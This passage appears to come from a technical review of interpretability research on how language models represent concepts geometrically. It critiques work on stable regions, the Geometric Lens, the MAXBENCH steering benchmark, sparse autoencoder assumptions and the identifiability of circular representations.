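Regions can also be grouped by their effect on the model's output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for neighbourhoods in which small changes to an activation barely affect the output. They recorded the activations A and B at the last token of two prompts, after the first layer. Then they ran the model on the first prompt, replaced its activation with

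A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original value. If the later layers responded linearly, this distance would grow steadily with α.

Janiak and colleagues gradually moved an internal activation of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and measured how much the output changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. They conclude that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and the second two in the same one.

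They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, in Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were close to linear. When they changed the activation after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead, the jump was smoother but still clear. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

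Whether the regions correspond to meanings is less clear. Among the 1,000 pairs, those with the most gradual changes consistently had passages that ended in the same token, such as "the" or a comma, even when the passages had nothing else in common. After only one layer, the activation at the last position may still mostly reflect the token there. The regions in the hand-picked examples also match the model's predictions of what comes next better than they match meanings. The pair "to call her" and "to call him" counted as dissimilar and produced a jump, although "her" and "him" are closely related. The likely continuation is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him".

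The boundaries may also depend on the prompt. After the replacement, later layers still attend to the earlier tokens of the first prompt, so the same activation could be in the middle of a stable region in one sentence and near an edge in another. The flat stretches do not rule out that the model represents concepts as directions, because thresholds that remove interference would produce them too.

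Janiak and colleagues estimate that stable regions are much larger than linear regions. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, they counted the gates (units that control how much of another unit's output passes through) whose sign differed between the two ends of a path. Typically, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign, while the path seemed, judging by the output, to cross only one boundary between stable regions.

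Many of the gates in this count could switch at the jump rather than within a stable region, because they respond to the last layer's input, which may itself change mostly at the jump. Counting the gates that switch along the flat part of a path, in every layer, would be more convincing. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on size is indirect.

### From ReLU networks to transformers

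Ma and Wolfinger group linear regions by the token that the model would eventually predict from them. Most transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so to extend the theory to them, Ma and Wolfinger first replace each smooth function with a small ReLU network that approximates it closely on a chosen dataset. The predictions should stay the same on that data, but the linear regions belong to the approximation. A smooth curve can be approximated with ten straight pieces or a hundred, and the model does not determine the number. Many models also divide activations by their length, which is not an affine operation in any region.

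Attention is a harder problem, because its weights come from a softmax. Ma and Wolfinger describe work by Su and Liu (2026) that treats a single attention head as a power diagram. If the keys kⱼ are fixed and the query q can vary, then

‖q − kⱼ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q · kⱼ

so the key with the highest dot product has the smallest Laguerre distance, with weight ‖kⱼ‖². Each cell contains the queries that attend most to one particular token. These cells change with every prompt, since the keys do. They also show only which token gets the most attention, while the head's output is still a weighted average over all of them.

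Ma and Wolfinger instead start from a prompt with only one token. The token can attend only to itself, so every attention weight is 1 and attention becomes a linear map. With ReLU units and no length normalisation, the whole model is then piecewise affine.

For longer prompts, they separate this one-token computation from the rest. In a single head, let s be what the token's own value vector would contribute with a weight of 1, let vⱼ be the same for each earlier token, and let π be the actual attention weights. The head adds

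π(own) s + Σ πⱼvⱼ = s + [Σ πⱼvⱼ − (1 − π(own)) s]

to the residual stream. The s outside the brackets belongs to the one-token computation, and Ma and Wolfinger treat the part in brackets as a push from the context, which can move the activation into a region that leads to a different token. The equation is exact, but the bracket contains more than the influence of other tokens. If a head gives the token itself a weight of 0.1, the bracket also subtracts nine-tenths of s.

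### The Geometric Lens

Ma and Wolfinger label a middle-layer activation with a method they call the Geometric Lens. They run the activation through the remaining layers without further context, by setting the token's attention to itself to 1 and its attention to other tokens to 0 in every later attention head. The label is the most probable output token.

Activations in the same linear region can have different labels. Suppose the outputs of the two units in the earlier example are the logits of "dog" and "cat". Both units are on at (2, 0) and at (2, 3). The logits are 2 and 1 at the first point, so its label is "dog", but they are 2 and 4 at the second, so its label is "cat". Giving every region a single label therefore also requires cutting the regions along the walls of the output layer. Each label then covers a union of many small convex pieces, and this union need not be convex or even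 connected.

The Geometric Lens runs the activation through the model's remaining layers, which the logit lens skips. It needs no training and, unlike Patchscopes, no second prompt. The choice of prompt can affect the result in Patchscopes, where the default is a list of repeated items, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?".

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Geometric Lens settled on "Paris" with a leading space around layer 24 or 25 of Phi-2, about as late as the logit lens did. Between layers 20 and 25, the Geometric Lens ranked "Paris" without the space first, which neither of the other lenses did. Ma and Wolfinger interpret this as the model retrieving the fact before it determines the grammatical form. Another possibility is that the model normally uses the earlier tokens to choose the version with a space, and the lens cuts off access to those tokens.

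On average over 249 questions about capitals, Patchscopes reached the final answer around layer 18, while the logit lens and the Geometric Lens reached it only in the last several layers. The logit lens fluctuated more than the Geometric Lens near the end. Without a ground truth, neither an early answer nor a steady one shows which lens is right.

### The fictional-cities test

Ma and Wolfinger therefore compared the lenses on a task with known answers. A typical prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then ends with an unfinished sentence about which city the Louvre is in. The correct answer is still Paris, but the models usually named one of the two cities in the prompt. GPT-5.5 wrote 100 factual prompts for each of Paris, London and Berlin. The table gives the share of correct answers from the model's normal output and from each lens at layer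 20.

| Model | Answer | Normal output | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Paris | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Phi-2 | London | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Phi-2 | Berlin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Paris | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | London | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Berlin | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
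| Gemma-2-9B | Paris | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | London | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Berlin | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Paris | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | London | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Berlin | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

The Geometric Lens had a large and consistent advantage over the other two lenses on Berlin. On Paris, it tied with Patchscopes in Gemma-2-9B and led by one prompt in 100 in Phi-2, although Ma and Wolfinger state that it outperformed the others in each case. All three lenses almost always failed on London in Gemma-2-9B.

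The choice of layer favours the Geometric Lens. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 because that lens had tended to give factually correct tokens between layers 20 and 25 on the earlier prompts. They used the same layer in all four models, although Phi-2 and Llama-3.1-8B have 32 layers, Gemma-2-2B has 26 and Gemma-2-9B has 42. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B but less than halfway through Gemma-2-9B. Patchscopes might do better at an earlier layer and the logit lens at a later one, so a fairer test would compare the lenses at every layer, or choose the best layer for each on separate prompts.

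The test also needs a control for famous cities. In Ma and Wolfinger's examples, the prompt names two cities in one country, such as Edinburgh and Manchester in the United Kingdom, and the correct answer is that country's capital. A lens could score well by returning the best-known city associated with the names in the prompt, without any information about the Louvre. Prompts about landmarks in Nice or Munich would show whether this happens.

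### Is the outcome without context the meaning?

Ma and Wolfinger argue that the label should count as the ground truth for a hidden activation because the trained model alone determines it. But the label also depends on how one removes the context. Keeping each head's actual weight on the token itself and deleting only the contributions of other tokens would also remove the context, but could produce a different label. Setting every head's self-attention to 1 may also create activations unlike any that the later layers processed in training.

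A more basic objection is that an activation can affect more than the next-token prediction at its own position. In "The capital of France is", attention carries information from the activation at "France" to later positions. The label for that activation might be "is" or a comma, neither of which contains any information about France. In general, the label leaves out any information that has an effect only in combination with other tokens.

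More narrowly, the label shows what the model would predict if it stopped gathering context after a given layer. On this reading, the fictional-cities results suggest that some activations at layer 20 already favour Paris and that later attention helps change the answer to Lyon. One could test this by blocking only the attention to the sentence about swapped names in the layers after layer 20.

Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that they have not yet addressed causal intervention. A direct test would be to move an activation across the boundary between "Lyon" and "Paris", leaving the context in place, and check whether the model's answer changes. Janiak and colleagues did keep the context in place, so the boundaries of their stable regions may differ from those of the labelled regions.

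### What the regions predict

The proposal that a concept is a union of linear regions makes almost no predictions about probes unless it includes a rule for grouping the regions. Without such a rule, the union can have any shape, so a linear probe may fail to detect a concept even if the model uses it. A successful linear probe isn't evidence against the proposal, because some unions have flat boundaries.

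Linear regions also give no reason to expect clusters, since the boundary between two regions can run through the densest part of the data. Stable regions do suggest clusters, but only in layers after the one where the regions are found. If those later layers turn many different activations into nearly the same output, activations that start in the same stable region should move closer together, relative to those in other regions, as they pass through the network.

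The predictions about interference are more distinctive. If mentioning Wednesday moves an activation slightly within a stable region, the output should hardly change, but a slightly larger shift that crosses the region's edge should change it a lot. Steering should also have little effect until it is strong enough to push the activation across the edge, so the strength needed should depend on how far from the edge the activation starts.

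## Experiments that compare the geometries

Most of the tests so far examined one geometry at a time, each using its own models, layers and scores. Comparing geometries directly requires fitting several shapes to the same concepts and scoring them all the same way. MAXBENCH, a benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, does this for ten methods.

### How MAXBENCH works

The benchmark covers four concepts with categories (animals, countries, vehicles and plants) and two with ordered values (days and years). GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each member of a concept, all ending with its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." Appapogu and colleagues removed the name and recorded the activation at the last remaining token, in one layer each of Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B. The ten methods assume five geometries:

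- One direction: the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept (DiffMean-r1), or a direction trained for steering (ReFT-r1).
- An affine subspace: five methods that all use the mean of the concept's activations as the offset. They get their directions from principal components, factor analysis, two kinds of linear probe, or the differences between class means.
- Several directions: the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that best predict the concept.
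- A Gaussian cluster: the best-matching cluster from a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) with 9,000 clusters.
- A curve: a spline through the mean activation for each value, which requires an ordered concept.

They then drew random points from each fitted shape. For every shape except the curve, a point is

s = Lz + b

where the columns of L are the shape's directions, z is a list of Gaussian random numbers and b is the offset. The offset is zero for single directions and SAE latents. Each point steered the model by the formula h → (1 − α)h + αs while it answered a general instruction unrelated to the concept. With five test instructions and 30 points for each, this gave 150 answers per shape. They repeated the fits on subsets of the data that left out some members or a whole category, such as all mammals.

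### Scoring exclusivity and coverage

Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept clearly appeared, whether the text was fluent and whether it followed the instruction. Appapogu and colleagues use the concept score to measure exclusivity, since every point from a shape that contains only animals should produce an animal. But an answer that mentions both an animal and a country can still get full marks for animals, so the score does not penalise a shape for containing other concepts.

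Coverage has its own diversity score. If pᵢ is the share of all animal mentions that go to animal i, the diversity of individual animals is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 150

The diversity of categories is calculated with the same formula and divided by the log of the number of categories. The diversity score is the sum of the two. The animal data contain 30 animals in six categories, plus a seventh category for anything else. Answers that mentioned all 30 animals equally often would score 0.68 + 0.92 = 1.60, while those that mentioned only the five mammals would score 0.32.

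The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. Three scores of 2 and one of 0.5 give 1.14, compared with an ordinary average of 1.63.

### Which shapes steered best

The table gives the overall scores, averaged over the concepts. It also includes two baselines: random points around the concept's centroid, with no preferred directions, and a prompt that tells the model to talk about the concept.

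| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine subspace (five methods) | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| MFA cluster | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| DiffMean-r1 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random points around the centroid | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
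| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine subspaces clearly outscore the other shapes in Gemma-3-1B. In Llama, SAE latents and DiffMean-r1 come within about 0.1 of most of them, and in Qwen the MFA cluster scores slightly higher. Only the affine methods consistently beat single directions, though Appapogu and colleagues state this of multidimensional methods in general. The MFA cluster, which is also multidimensional, scores below DiffMean-r1 in two of the four models.

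The affine methods' scores changed little between one dimension and 16, so a line through the centroid did nearly as well as a larger subspace. The benchmark therefore does not determine how many dimensions a concept has.

Prompting, which uses no geometry, beat every fitted shape in the three larger models. In Llama, it had a concept score of 1.98, while no affine method scored above 0.95. These results show that the larger models can write about the concepts much more reliably than they did when steered with any of the shapes. The smaller Gemma-3-1B often failed to mention the concept even when told to.

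As a control, Appapogu and colleagues fitted the same shapes to a list of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain" and "door". If the methods find real structure, this list should score worse than the real concepts. It did in Gemma-3-1B and Llama, but some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns in Gemma-3-27B and, with some methods, in Qwen. Either the benchmark does not include the shape of those concepts, or the methods failed to find it.

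### Curves and planes for the days of the week

Appapogu and colleagues restrict the main test of the curve to the days of the week. The table gives the scores for the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline, all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Affine subspace (five methods) | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
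| MFA cluster | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE latents | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| DiffMean-r1 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The spline through all seven days scores highest in Gemma-3-27B, ties with the best affine method in Qwen and scores below all five affine methods in Llama. The affine methods lacked some of the days, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the spline ties with the best affine method in Gemma-3-27B and scores below all five in Qwen and Llama.

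Random sampling may also be a poor way to tell a circle from the plane that contains it. Gaussian points around the circle's centre are spread evenly across all angles, and Engels and colleagues found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. Points from the plane should therefore produce the seven days about as evenly as points from the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues found that manifold steering had an advantage along the path from one day to another, which MAXBENCH does not measure.

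### Does the design favour shapes with a location?

Removing the offset from the affine methods lowered their scores in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the centroid beat every method without an offset and came within 0.15 to 0.20 of the affine methods. Appapogu and colleagues suggest that this may indirectly support the view of concepts as prototypes. Random points did badly in the other models, which suggests that the directions matter too. But in Qwen, the text they produced scored 0.27 out of 2 for fluency, so the noise may have been too strong for that model.

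The benchmark's sampling and steering put pure directions at a disadvantage. With an offset of zero, a random point along a direction is as likely to lie on the negative side as on the positive side, so about half of the samples for "animal" push away from animals. If those samples never produce an animal, the average concept score cannot exceed 1. The averages for the two single-direction methods were between 0.30 and 0.75.

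Moving towards such a point also shrinks everything in the activation outside the chosen direction, by half when α = 0.5. This includes whatever all activations have in common. The offset of an affine subspace contains this common part, so the affine methods preserve it. Some of the offset's benefit may therefore be unrelated to the concept. One could test this by giving every concept the same offset, the mean activation over general text.

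Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers commonly steer by adding a single direction, and that this often works. They did not use addition because it greatly reduced the diversity of the answers, which often mentioned only a few members of the concept. This is a reasonable concern in a benchmark of coverage, and it suggests that a single direction does not completely describe "animal". But directions are displacements, and Shafran and colleagues add them rather than move towards them. Scoring every method under both formulas would show how much the choice affects the ranking.

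The comparison between affine subspaces and clusters is also only partly a test of geometry, because a sample from either is a centroid plus a random combination of a few directions. The affine methods learned their centroids and directions from examples of the concept, while the MFA learned its clusters from general text. Limiting the MFA to one cluster per concept may also have worsened its results.

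MAXBENCH did not test power-diagram cells or category polytopes. Polytopes would be easy to add, because random weighted averages of a polytope's corners give sample points inside it. Cells would be harder. In a model without output biases, they extend to infinity, so the researcher would have to decide how far out to sample. At the output layer, every point in the "dog" cell makes "dog" the top prediction by definition, so a high concept score there would be uninformative. A useful test would therefore need regions from a middle layer. The only direct comparison so far between cells and other geometries is Ma and Wolfinger's separability test.

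### Each type of SAE assumes a geometry

MAXBENCH used one published SAE for each model. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the type of SAE matters, because each type can isolate only concepts arranged in a certain way. The argument is about the region of activation space where a latent is active.

In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, which use a different threshold function. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest latents, so whether one latent is active depends on the others. It can isolate concepts that differ in angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every activation, even if some concepts vary in many more dimensions than others.

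Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative SAE called SpaDE, which compares an activation with a set of learned prototypes. It gives nearby prototypes positive weights that add up to one, and gives distant ones a weight of zero. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, which is close to the view of concepts as points.

In one synthetic test, the concepts were Gaussian clusters in a plane, at different distances from the origin. A line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1), but scored at most 0.5 on an inner cluster. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension.

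They also trained the SAEs on activations from the vision model DINOv2 for photographs in ten classes. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes more closely than the best latents of the other SAEs, and reached an F1 score of 1 for four classes, including French horns and gas pumps.

These results show that an SAE can miss a concept that the activations clearly represent. They are weaker evidence that concepts are clusters. The synthetic clusters have exactly the shape that SpaDE assumes, and the photograph classes exclude one another, which suits SpaDE because its weights add up to one. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. The F1 scores also measure only single latents, and several ReLU latents together might isolate a concept that none can isolate alone.

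The type of SAE also affects what researchers see in a language model. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points around the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B and marked which latent was strongest at each point. TopK latents divided the space by angle, while standard ReLU latents divided it with flat boundaries. A researcher who saw only one of these plots could mistake the assumptions of the SAE for the geometry of the model.

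### Why a good fit proves little

A seemingly neutral way to compare shapes is to check how many new examples of a concept each one contains. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capsule Lens* with five shapes, using visual and textual concepts in several models. They made each shape just large enough to contain 50 examples, then tested it on 50 new ones.

| Shape | What it limits | New examples inside |
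|---|---|---|
| Cone | angle from an axis | 97.5% |
| Ball | distance from a centre | 97.0% |
| Band | smallest and largest length | 96.2% |
| Capsule | angle, smallest and largest length | 94.3% |
| Box | smallest and largest value of every coordinate | 1.2% |

We can predict most of these figures without knowing anything about the concepts. The chance that a new value exceeds the largest of 50 earlier ones from the same source is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A band has two limits, so it should miss about 4% of new examples, and a capsule has three, so it should miss about 6%. A box has two limits for each of hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a new example will almost always fall outside at least one.

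The shapes also contained many activations that lacked the concept. When half of the test activations had the concept, 58% of those inside the capsule had it, compared with 51% of those inside the band. Tang and colleagues prefer the capsule partly because it describes angle and length separately, which is convenient for tracking changes during training. The coverage figures are no evidence that concepts are capsules rather than cones or balls.

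### Four descriptions of one circle

The deeper difficulty is that several geometries can describe the same activations almost perfectly. This is a problem of *identification*: the data do not determine which description is correct. Suppose that the activations for times of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. At least four descriptions fit:

| Description | Fixed parts | Recorded for each activation |
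|---|---|---|
| Plane | a centre and two directions | two coordinates |
| Curve | a centre, two directions and a radius | one angle |
| 12 Gaussian clusters | 12 centroids, each with one direction along the circle | a cluster and one coordinate |
| 12 directions | 12 evenly spaced vectors from the centre | the strengths of two neighbouring vectors |

The plane, the curve and the 12 directions all reproduce the circle exactly. The clusters replace each twelfth of the circle with a straight segment that is never more than about 3% of the radius away from the arc. We therefore can't use reconstruction error to choose between these descriptions. We can't use a linear probe either, because its reading depends on the activation, not on how we describe it.

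The choice isn't unique even within one type of description. Rotating all 12 directions by 15 degrees gives a new set that reproduces the circle just as well, and the clusters can start anywhere on the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem with artificial activations, made by adding together points from known circles, spheres, helices and other shapes. They trained TopK SAEs on the same activations with different numbers of active latents. With about four active, a small group of latents spanned each shape. With fewer, each shape broke into pieces across unrelated latents, and with many more, redundant latents overlapped.

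They also measured whether pairs of latents tend to be active together, after accounting for how often each one is active. This measure, called the *coupling*, is positive for latents that jointly span a curve and negative for latents that each cover a separate stretch of it. Couplings can therefore show how an SAE has divided up a curve, but not which division the model uses, if any, because the same circle can produce either pattern.

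### Measurements that could separate the descriptions

The four descriptions make different predictions about places where there are no activations. One test compares the probability density that each description assigns to new activations. If activations lie near a circle, a single round Gaussian in the plane is densest at the circle's centre, where there are none. If the noise is a tenth of the radius, a ring gives a typical new activation about three times the density that the Gaussian does. This result would count against the Gaussian, but 12 thin clusters arranged in a circle would do almost as well as the ring.

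Testing intermediate values can help show whether a model represents a concept as a continuous curve or as isolated clusters. Engels and colleagues tested phrases for early and late Monday in Mistral, and the results favoured a curve but did not rule out overlapping clusters.

Another test is to move an activation straight outwards from the centre of the circle. If distance from the centre represents the strength of a concept, the model should become more confident about the day. If a day is a position, the effect should weaken once the activation has passed that position. If the model uses only the angle, its answer should stay the same. Engels and colleagues mostly found that the answer stayed the same. However, within the plane, the same result would follow if each day had a centre and the model chose the nearest one, because seven evenly spaced centres produce wedge-shaped cells that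 meet in the middle of the circle. The two descriptions are compatible, because activations can lie on a circle while the model divides the space around them into cells.

To test whether a particular set of 12 directions is special, researchers would have to examine the weights in later layers that take input from the plane. If the model uses those directions as separate features, its neurons and attention heads should respond more to them than to the same set rotated by 15 degrees. If the weights point evenly in all directions within the plane, the 12 directions are only one convenient way to describe the plane.
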